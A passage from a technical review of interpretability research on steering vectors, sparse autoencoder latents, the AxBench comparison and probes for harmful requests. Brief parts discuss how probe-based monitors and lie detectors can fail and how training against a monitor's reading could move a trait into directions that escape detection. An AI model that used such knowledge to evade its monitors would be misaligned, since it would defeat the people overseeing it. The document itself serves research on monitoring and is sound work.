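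In this second example, the network could still be storing *a* and *b* linearly, with vectors that add and whose lengths track how strongly each is present. Only the next layer's response is nonlinear, and a network without nonlinear responses could compute very little. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when its latents for Texas and for capitals combined to favour "Austin". Olah's conditions concern how a model stores its own features, whereas Hewitt measured how behaviour responds to vectors inserted from outside. The experiments therefore contradict Olah's definition only if the inserted vectors count as features of the model.

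Hewitt's results challenge the everyday use of steering vectors more directly. "Austin" is a sensible result of combining Texas with capitals, but Hewitt's third task is unrelated to the first two, so knowing exactly what each vector does alone would not help predict what the pair does.

### Turning a concept up and reading its strength

Hewitt's first experiment shows that raising a steering vector's strength can produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one. A test of an honesty vector at strength 2 therefore gives little evidence of how the model will behave at strength 4. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used on the Assistant Axis, adds a different amount to each token, so a test of it has to cover the whole range of amounts added in use.

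An operator who combines steering vectors has to test the combinations too. With 20 vectors there are 190 pairs to check, before considering strengths or groups of three. Hewitt cites two studies that found it hard to steer for several concepts at once, although both also offer ways to improve the results. Other researchers have successfully steered for the format and length of an answer together. Adding vectors together often works, but an operator can't tell whether a particular sum will work by testing each vector alone.

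Monitoring also depends on scaling, because the operator takes a higher reading along a direction to mean more of the concept. Along Hewitt's direction, a higher reading could indicate a different behaviour. But Hewitt only added vectors and did not test whether readings of ordinary activations have this problem.

A probe's reading can rise and fall with a model's answers without capturing what causes them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41 to 89 percent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it. Linear probes for truth shifted in the same direction, as if the models had come to believe the falsehoods. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only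 0 to 13 percent. Another probe, placed where the model generates its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer but accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. A lie detector built on such a probe could work well at first, then fail in a situation where its reading and the model's answer no longer move together.

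### Which directions are natural?

A defender of concept directions can reply that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent searches a space of thousands of dimensions for any vector that has the desired effect, and it may find one that pushes activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. A vector found this way shows what someone can make a network do, which may be quite different from what the network does by itself.

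The difference of means is computed from activations that the model produced. Suppose each activation in the group with the concept is *m* + *c* + noise, where *m* is what the two groups share and *c* is the concept's contribution, and each activation in the other group is *m* + noise. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's cancels *m* and leaves *c*, plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Adding the full difference to every activation in the second group makes that group's average equal to the first group's. In a 2026 essay on intuitions about steering vectors, Africa argued that their success makes sense in retrospect, partly because they are natural in some sense.

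Hewitt finds some merit in this intuition but rejects the objection, because averages in high-dimensional spaces are "odd, unnatural objects" too. If 100 activations of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only 0.1, and there may be no text that produces an activation like it. Hewitt also sees no reason to call the directions in a sparse autoencoder more natural than optimized ones. Hewitt cites several studies, including one of Hewitt's own, in which optimized vectors steer better than differences of means, with less loss of quality and fewer unwanted effects. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, and allows that such a definition may exist.

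The point about averages is weaker than it looks, because the difference between two averages can be a realistic change even if neither average is a realistic activation. Better steering shows that optimized vectors are useful, but a vector can reliably make a model write gloomy text without being what the model uses when it writes gloomy text unprompted. Still, Hewitt is right that the defenders need to give a definition. "Computed from real activations" is too loose, since a difference of means also includes anything else that distinguishes the two groups of examples.

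Networks tend to absorb small random changes to their activations, so one proposed definition is that a direction matters to the model if it should take a smaller push than a random direction to produce a large change in later layers. In preliminary experiments on three open models, differences of means for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell and male versus female passed this test. They took much smaller pushes than autoencoder directions, which mostly behaved like random ones. This result favours simple concept directions over dictionaries. But this test may not exclude Hewitt's vectors, because gradient descent selected them for their effect on what the model writes.

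### What a deliberate counterexample can prove

Hewitt's experiments refute the claims that a vector must represent a concept if adding it produces the behaviour, and that the behaviour must grow smoothly with the vector's strength. They can't show how common directions that break these rules are, because a search designed to find strange directions will find them even if they are extremely rare. An honesty vector made from a few hundred matched examples might still work as expected at every strength an operator would use.

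Hewitt accepts this and grants that some directions may be truly linear. But Hewitt argues that linearity that holds only in some contexts is an interesting approximation, too weak to rely on for safety.

The counterexample is more worrying because networks can learn something like it without being designed to. Hewitt points to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, which Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences. Those networks learned "onion-like" representations, in which the size of a vector helps to show an item's position in the sequence rather than how strongly something is present. Recurrent networks are not much like modern language models, so Hewitt wanted evidence from modern language models.

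Gradient descent also trains the models, and when Chen and colleagues penalized a trait's original direction during fine-tuning, it moved the trait to other directions. Training that rewards a model for keeping a monitor's reading low also searches for unusual directions, and it could find ones that no collection of ordinary examples would reveal.

### Days of the week on a circle

Even a linear concept may need more than one direction. In a separate paper from their study of reconstruction error, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. The models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

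A circle needs two dimensions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and the readings along Monday's direction are as follows:

| Day | Reading along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This single axis can detect Monday if the cut-off is high enough, but it can't tell Tuesday from Sunday. A second axis at right angles to it separates all seven days. An operator who steers in a straight line from Monday to Thursday and stops halfway gets a vector with a length of only 0.22, pointing midway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

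Olah's definition of linearity allows for such shapes, and in Anthropic's July 2024 updates Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt to them with little change. But Olah also warned that the shape visible in the few directions of greatest variation may not be the whole representation. The vectors for neighbouring points on a circle are nearly parallel, and a model that has to distinguish them may use further dimensions to do so. If the months form a circle, for example, the apparent noise around it could be what separates January from February.

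Hewitt considers the circles a mild exception, since they suggest only that cyclic concepts have cyclic representations, which a linear probe can still read. Honesty and harmfulness have no such obvious shape, so nobody knows in advance how many axes it takes to represent them.

### The same vector on different inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied greatly from one input to the next, even when the inputs resembled the examples used to make it. Part of the effect came from irrelevant properties of the test. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, some models were easier to steer toward an answer in a particular position, so a vector could seem to increase a trait partly by favouring that position.

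Vectors transferred reasonably well to differently worded prompts, though unevenly and usually with a smaller effect. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, because an operator usually wants a vector to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that steering failed for many behaviours in these tests at every layer and strength.

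An average can hide the inputs on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. If a vector raises honesty by 3 points on 70 inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the other 30, the average is still a gain of 1.5 points. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that all seven ways of wording the example prompts gave vectors with a positive average effect, but that the effect on individual inputs was often the opposite of the intended one.

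There are at least two explanations. The vector may be a bad estimate of a good direction, in which case better examples would help. Or the right change may depend on where the activation starts, so that no fixed vector is right for every input. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, favours something like the second explanation. Gao keeps a central axis for each concept but adds a plane at right angles to it, divided into sectors where the model is sensitive to steering and sectors where it isn't. Two inputs with the same value along the axis could then respond differently to the same steering vector.

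*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* presents a toy classification problem in which adding a fixed vector is not enough. Its method instead computes the vector to add from the activation, using a small number of directions. It did better than a fixed vector when the required change was complicated or the activation space was tightly constrained. For easy steering tasks it needed more data than a fixed vector did, so a single direction is still a sensible first attempt.

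### Counting the axes of a concept

Sometimes one word covers several things that a model represents separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared nine ways of extracting a steering vector for risk-taking in four open models. Each vector was tested at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behaviour. An operator who calibrated a "caution" direction on a model's self-reports could therefore leave its decisions almost unchanged.

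Refusal of harmful requests has a similar history. Researchers first tied it to a single direction, and later work tied it to several.

The number of directions needed also depends on whether the goal is to cause a behaviour or remove it. For some behaviours, researchers have found many orthogonal directions that produce much the same result. Adding any one of them is enough to cause the behaviour, but removing one leaves the others in place. The same asymmetry appeared for sycophancy.

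We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these candidates is the model's own direction. If a direction *n* has no effect on the later layers, adding any multiple of it to *v* doesn't change the steering effect. But it can completely change the readings when the vector is used as a monitor. An activation with a large component along *n* would score high on *v* + *n* and might score zero on *v*.

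### Dictionaries make the same assumption

The weighted sum in a sparse autoencoder's decoder relies on two conditions, that scaling a direction changes the intensity of its concept and that adding directions combines their concepts. If a direction meant different things at different strengths, a dictionary would still give it one latent, and a label based on the texts with the strongest activations would describe only one of those meanings. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its observed maximum had the effect its label suggested, but other latents are not guaranteed to match their labels that far outside their usual range. Olah thought that if either condition failed, dictionary research would be "back to the drawing board", and even how to interpret a model's weights would be an open question again.

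Dictionaries have also failed to confirm that steering vectors represent their concepts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a dictionary should decompose it into latents that include the one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of a small Gemma 2 model. The matching latent appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. The steering vectors may not represent their concepts, but it may equally be that the dictionary can't decompose them correctly. Autoencoders are trained on whole activations, while a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. That difference can point away from a feature, which a latent can't represent because its strength can't be negative.

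Nonlinearity probably weakens the case for a complete dictionary more than the case for a single vector, because the former depends on something close to Smith's strong hypothesis. Someone who uses a single vector at a fixed strength can test that exact setting on many inputs and keep it if it works, whichever theory of representation is correct. Hewitt similarly advises safety researchers to expect a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and to rely on strong evaluations of its resulting behaviour.

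## Steering a model toward a chosen concept: the AxBench comparison

Hewitt advises relying on strong evaluations, but before 2025 people who invented a steering method mostly tested it on a few behaviours and against few alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared concept directions, sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning and prompting on the same 500 concepts. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did worse than a difference of means. Several groups have since argued that sparse autoencoders did poorly because researchers picked the wrong latents.

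### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench uses two layers from each of two Gemma 2 chat models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for the latents in Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels per layer.

This choice helps the dictionaries because every concept on the test has a latent, whereas an operator who starts with their own concept may find none, as happened with the London boroughs. But if a label is wrong, the latent is tested on a concept it never represented, which puts the dictionaries at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues accept that wrong labels explain part of the dictionaries' poor results. They say the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

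The other methods learn each concept from 144 examples. In half, GPT-4o-mini works the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The other half are Gemma's unsteered answers. To test a method, Wu and colleagues steer Gemma at 14 different strengths while it answers ten everyday requests. They choose the strength that scores best on five of the requests and report its score on the other five.

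A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it follows the request (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the request is for a tomato soup recipe. An answer with a usable recipe and plenty about the bridge, but in clumsy English, might get 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency. Its overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge gets 0, 2 and 2. Its harmonic mean is zero, because 1/*c* grows without limit as the concept score *c* approaches zero. The ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer that only repeats the word "bridge" also scores zero, because it ignores the request.

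Averages on AxBench are therefore low, and they combine two kinds of failure. A method with an average of 0.165 might score 1.5 on 11 answers out of 100 and zero on the other 89. The zeros could come from steering too weakly to introduce the concept or so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

### Steering and detection give different rankings

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They report the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Some texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

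| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

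These are averages over the four layers. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses gradient descent to train one vector per concept for both detection and steering.

The difference of means steered slightly better than the dictionaries. It beat the labelled latent in 59 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and both scored far below prompting. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction but scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, which supports Hewitt's view that optimized vectors steer better than averages. Training doesn't guarantee better steering, though, since a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely came last with 0.026.

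Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores for difference of means and for latents hardly changed. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but newer models follow instructions much better than Gemma 2 does, so the gap between prompting and the other two methods may well have grown.

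The three best methods for detection were difference of means, linear probes and ReFT-r1, with no significant difference between them, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Most of these concepts are obvious from the words in the text, so a high score here is weak evidence that a method can detect deception, and detection under changed conditions needs separate tests. Rare concepts were harder for every method. In a test on one layer of the smaller model, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1 percent contained it. The F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the labelled latents.

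Dictionaries may steer badly partly because the latent that best detects a concept is apparently no better at producing it than the latent chosen by its published label. The two rows for latents compare these choices. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the 144 examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly.

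### Latents that respond and latents that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) base their reply on the difference between input features, which mainly respond to something in the text, and output features, which mainly change what the model writes next.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first list the tokens a latent should promote. A model's last step turns an activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They apply this step to the latent's direction and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

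For the output score, they greatly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether the listed tokens become likelier. They take the highest-ranked token on the list and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the latent amplified minus *P* without it. If amplification raises the token from almost no chance to first place with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

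A latent in layer 8 of Gemma responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it does nothing useful at low strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its listed words are forms of "hair". Steering with it at the right strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

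Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third. Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in the rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
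| Latents in the rerun, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents are competitive with ReFT-r1, which needs labelled examples of each concept. But three-quarters of the improvement at layer 31 came before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of requests or an unstable judge could explain this. They didn't rerun the other methods, so a judge that gave higher scores would have raised only the dictionaries' results. The filter also removes concepts from the test, whereas the other methods' scores cover all 500. An operator who wants to steer toward a removed concept gets no benefit from the higher average.

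The output score may also work poorly for the concepts that matter most for safety, because it represents a concept as a list of words. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract concepts in those layers. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, from the middle of GPT-4o, changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

Choosing latents by their effects still seems sound. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders of five designs on three models and compared their automated interpretability scores with their steering scores. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.30, so the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries and disappeared for the densest.

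The same team also proposed choosing latents by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while choosing latents by output score raised it to 0.233. A dictionary's interpretability didn't predict how much this selection improved its steering, so interpretability is at best a rough guide to how well a dictionary will steer.

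### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also blame the labels. They labeled latents with user-chosen tags instead of a language model's descriptions. The tags came from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and name topics such as "baseball". A tag became a latent's label if the latent was active on most posts with that tag and on few others.

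They did this for 11 forums and two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 requests, using cross-validation so that no strength was scored on the requests used to choose it.

On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatically written label. The latents nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the difference must come from fluency and following the request. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering with latents as "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in production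 than in research.

This reply avoids one weakness of the first because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents, using the labels from Neuronpedia. The scores were roughly in line with AxBench's, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the improvement. The judge was sometimes too strict, giving a concept score of zero to answers clearly about the right topic. The choice of steering strength doesn't explain much either. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept, though with fewer requests.

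The selection of pairs matters far more. The pipeline searches every combination of tag and latent and keeps the 50 best. It chooses them before any steering, so steering results don't affect the selection. But if a forum has 500 usable tags, the result covers at most a tenth of them. It shows that a dictionary contains good steering latents for some concepts, and that people can find them with labelled text. AxBench measures how well a method does on a concept that somebody else has picked. An operator who wants less sycophancy also starts with a fixed concept and can't switch to one with a better latent.

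Sparse autoencoders are attractive partly because they learn without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs thousands of labelled posts to identify which latents to use. With labelled examples of a concept, an operator could compute a difference of means or train a vector directly. Still, one labelling run covers many concepts. The output score improved the results only modestly, so most of the gain came from good labels.

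### What a label doesn't predict

Even a correct label may describe only what activates a latent, not what steering with it does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, all related to social bias or political views, using multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge. General knowledge scores held up for all 29 latents when the steering factor was between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

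Within the safe range, many effects were as expected. Strengthening a latent for opposition to abortion made Claude choose anti-abortion answers much more often. Others were surprising. Strengthening a latent for discussions of gender bias, which someone might do to reduce that bias, raised the gender-bias score by 10 percent and the age-bias score by 13 percent. The anti-abortion latent also changed Claude's answers about immigration by 21.6 points, compared with only 3.9 for a latent specifically about immigration.

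Latents for neutrality and for considering several perspectives lowered bias in all nine categories tested, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is one of the better results for steering with a dictionary, but finding these latents required testing every latent on every measure. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts affected the political answers about as precisely as the latents did. Anthropic didn't compare the latents with a difference of means.

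Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a latent's effect can also change in kind as the steering strength increases. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the small chat models they studied, they examined a latent that activated most strongly on disclaimers, such as a model's reminders that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction should have raised that share, but at a strength of 500 the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone.

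Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so some of this change is ordinary breakdown. In the Gemma 2 2B replication, subtracting a similar latent replaced the disclaimers with a voice that spoke as "we", and the text stayed coherent. Hewitt had to search for a direction whose effect changed with steering strength, whereas these latents came from public dictionaries. A planned screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent switch, but this is weak evidence about how common such switches are, because Qwen's text degraded at strengths lower than those needed to change its voice.

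Latents can also have joint effects that testing them one at a time would miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen latents labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, none of which relates to recipes. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a soup recipe. Suppressing all three at the same strength produced recipes with placeholders instead of ingredients. To check whether this happened only because the activations changed more, they added random directions that distorted the activations equally. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

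Standard checks for repetition and length also missed much of the damage. In some settings they flagged no degenerate text, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Other steering studies that rely on such checks may have overlooked the same problem.

### Why a dictionary misreads a steering vector

If dictionaries are better for reading than for steering, an operator could steer with a difference of means and use a dictionary to check what it contains, such as whether a "corrigibility" vector, meant to make a model accept correction, also includes flattery. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, and the result was meaningless. The dictionary's most active latent for the corrigibility vector had a strength of 95, and the same latent was the most active for a vector of zeros,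 with a strength of 89. Four of the top five latents were the same for both vectors.

The encoder's output came mostly from the constant it adds for each latent. Training tunes this constant to ordinary activations, which share a large component regardless of the text. For this latent, the shared component contributes roughly −86 and the constant is 86.2, so the two normally cancel. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because scaling can't restore the component that the subtraction removed.

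The second problem is that a latent's strength can't be negative, so a latent can't represent a steering vector pointing away from its feature. Of the latents active on either set of corrigibility examples, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative examples, and the encoder sets those latents to zero.

It may also report other latents in their place. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 0, so removing one unit of feature 1 is the same as adding one unit each of features 2 and 3:

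$$-d_1 = d_2 + d_3$$

The readings of −*d*₁ along the three directions are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. After the ReLU, features 2 and 3 seem to be present, though the vector was only meant to remove feature 1. Mayne and colleagues found a real case in which one latent was active on the negative examples and another, pointing in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), was rarely active on either set. The dictionary gave the first latent a strength of zero and included the second in its decomposition of the vector.

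These problems weaken Shukla's finding that dictionaries almost never confirm what a steering vector represents, to the extent that Shukla fed the vectors directly into an encoder. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the dictionary on the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting the results. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, each comparison includes two sets of reconstruction errors.

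### Vectors built with a dictionary's help

Several later methods use this order of steps to make a better steering vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce the influence of whatever a difference of means picks up besides the concept. They run each example through a dictionary, find the *k* latents that most consistently separate the positive and negative sets, and multiply only those latents' strengths by a factor *m*. Then they rebuild the activations, add back the original reconstruction error, and compute the difference of means as usual.

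The new vector *v*′ is related to the ordinary one, *v*, by

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left(\bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-}\right) d_j$$

where the two averages are latent *j*'s mean strength on the positive and negative examples, and *d*ⱼ is its direction. The method is called denoising, but the formula shows that all of the original vector is still there. With *m* between 10 and 100, the selected latents simply outweigh the rest.

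On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate, meaning the increase in the share of answers that go the intended way, rose for all six concepts, including from 18 to 24 percent for sycophancy, from 20 to 36 percent for political speech, and from 28 to 30 percent for corrigibility. With 50 test prompts per concept, the improvement for corrigibility amounts to one answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried many combinations of *k* and *m*, which the plain vectors don't have, so some of the gain may come from this extra tuning.

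Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, build the vector entirely from latents, typically hundreds of them, some with negative weights. They found that some random selections from a wider pool of latents did better than the highest-ranked ones. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, which can leave some of a concept's latents ranked too low to be included. Their method adds latents whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones.

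In a test of making Llama 2 7B less toxic, an ordinary difference-of-means vector raised the success rate from 63 to 68 percent. A vector built from the top-ranked latents reached 81 percent, and adding their neighbours raised that to 85 percent. The gains on Gemma 2 2B were much smaller, and on one of the three tasks the difference of means slightly outperformed every dictionary method.

These results make a reasonable case for using dictionaries to filter concept directions. This use still requires labelled examples, as a difference of means does, and a mixture of several hundred latents is much harder to read than a single labelled entry. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete, but it must contain enough useful latents for the concept. Optimization may matter more than the dictionary. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used gradient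 ascent on a dictionary's latents to steer a model toward six levels of a scheme for classifying learning tasks. On AxBench's scale, this method scored 0.950 on one level, compared with 0.907 for optimizing without a dictionary and 0.752 for a difference of means. On another level, the two optimized methods were almost equal, at 1.399 and 1.389.

### Practical tasks

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on practical tasks rather than on getting a model to mention a topic. One test measures whether steering alone can impose a rule on a model's answers, such as writing in lowercase, using no commas or ending with a fixed sentence. On Gemma 2 9B, stating the rule in the prompt worked 89.9 percent of the time. Steering with a difference of means worked 33.4 percent of the time, and steering with a sparse autoencoder latent worked 19.2 percent of the time. No internal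 method produced the fixed ending on any of the three models.

In a second test, the model had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask for missing information or decline. It made the right decision 46.3 percent of the time when steered with the latent, 44.3 percent with difference of means and 65.7 percent with prompting. After the user supplied the missing information, difference of means did slightly better than the latent, at 25.3 percent compared with 24.0 percent.

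Steering with internal directions worked best for judging whether an agent's next command was unsafe. The unsteered Gemma was right 33.8 percent of the time. Prompting raised this to 48.9 percent, and a direction computed by Zou and colleagues' principal-component method raised it to 51.1 percent. Steering with the sparse autoencoder latent made no difference. Cai and colleagues used a dictionary only with Gemma, so we can infer little from these figures about dictionaries for other models.

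For ordinary requests, an operator who wants a certain style or topic should ask for it in the prompt. But Wu and colleagues point out that jailbreaks can get around prompts, which is one reason to want control that doesn't depend on the model's instructions. Their steering scores come from everyday requests, so they don't measure how well steering resists jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they used activation capping along a single axis against persona jailbreaks.

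## Detecting harmful requests with probes and with dictionaries

On AxBench, where the concept was usually obvious from the words in the text, linear probes and differences of means were slightly better at detection than the best latents. Harmful requests are harder to detect because an attacker can disguise one, and an innocent user can write about the same subject in the same words. Attackers will also use disguises that are missing from the detector's training examples.

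Researchers hoped that dictionaries would help detect harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. A linear probe on raw activations has a weight for each of several thousand numbers, so it can use anything that separates the training examples, including accidental differences. If only the harmless examples contain questions, the probe will partly learn to detect question marks, and it will score harmful requests phrased as questions too low. A sparse probe reads only a few of the dictionary's latents. If those latents stand for concepts such as violence or theft, the probe has fewer accidental differences to use, and a person can check the list for any latents that don't belong. Researchers predicted that both probes would do well on inputs like the training data, and that the sparse one would do better on new kinds of input.

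Some early evidence supported this. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used raw activations. AUROC, which AxBench also uses to measure detection, is here the chance that a classifier scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. On another test set, raw activations did slightly better, and the team called them a strong baseline.

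### Harmful intent in Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct test of the prediction. (Lewis Smith also wrote the essay on the strong feature hypothesis.) Their classifiers were meant to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would comply.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones and made others harmless by asking only for a trivial operation on the text. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some that sound toxic but aren't. Its jailbreaks and trivial operations didn't appear in the training set.

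All the classifiers used activations from the same layer. One was an ordinary linear probe, and the others used either the best single latent from a Gemma Scope dictionary or between 2 and 50 latents. Because the original dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own chat answers, the team also trained them further on chat data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Single latents did much worse and could not properly separate even the training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 latents separated them almost perfectly and did as well on new prompts of the same kind. It did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

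A score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so this test could not have shown a large advantage for dictionaries. A sparse probe could have matched that score, but it scored lower.

### What the reconstruction lost

The sparse probes might have failed only because they used so few latents. To check, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on every latent. On familiar test prompts, this probe scored about 0.002 lower than the probe trained on raw activations. On the unfamiliar set, it scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the one trained on chat data.

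The team's post describes these differences as "slightly" worse performance in one place and "significantly" worse in another. A score of 0.999 means that the probe ranks about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order. With a score 0.048 lower, it would misrank about 49 in 1,000.

If *e* is the reconstruction error, a linear probe with weights *w* gets its reading from two sources:

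$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A probe trained on the reconstruction can't use the error term. It could still classify familiar prompts, so the dictionary had kept some information about harmful intent. But some of the information needed to recognize harmful intent under new disguises was apparently in the error. Bricken and colleagues had found something similar in their 2024 work on biological weapons, where a classifier trained only on the error did about as well as one trained on latents or raw activations. They suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves a remnant of every feature in the error.

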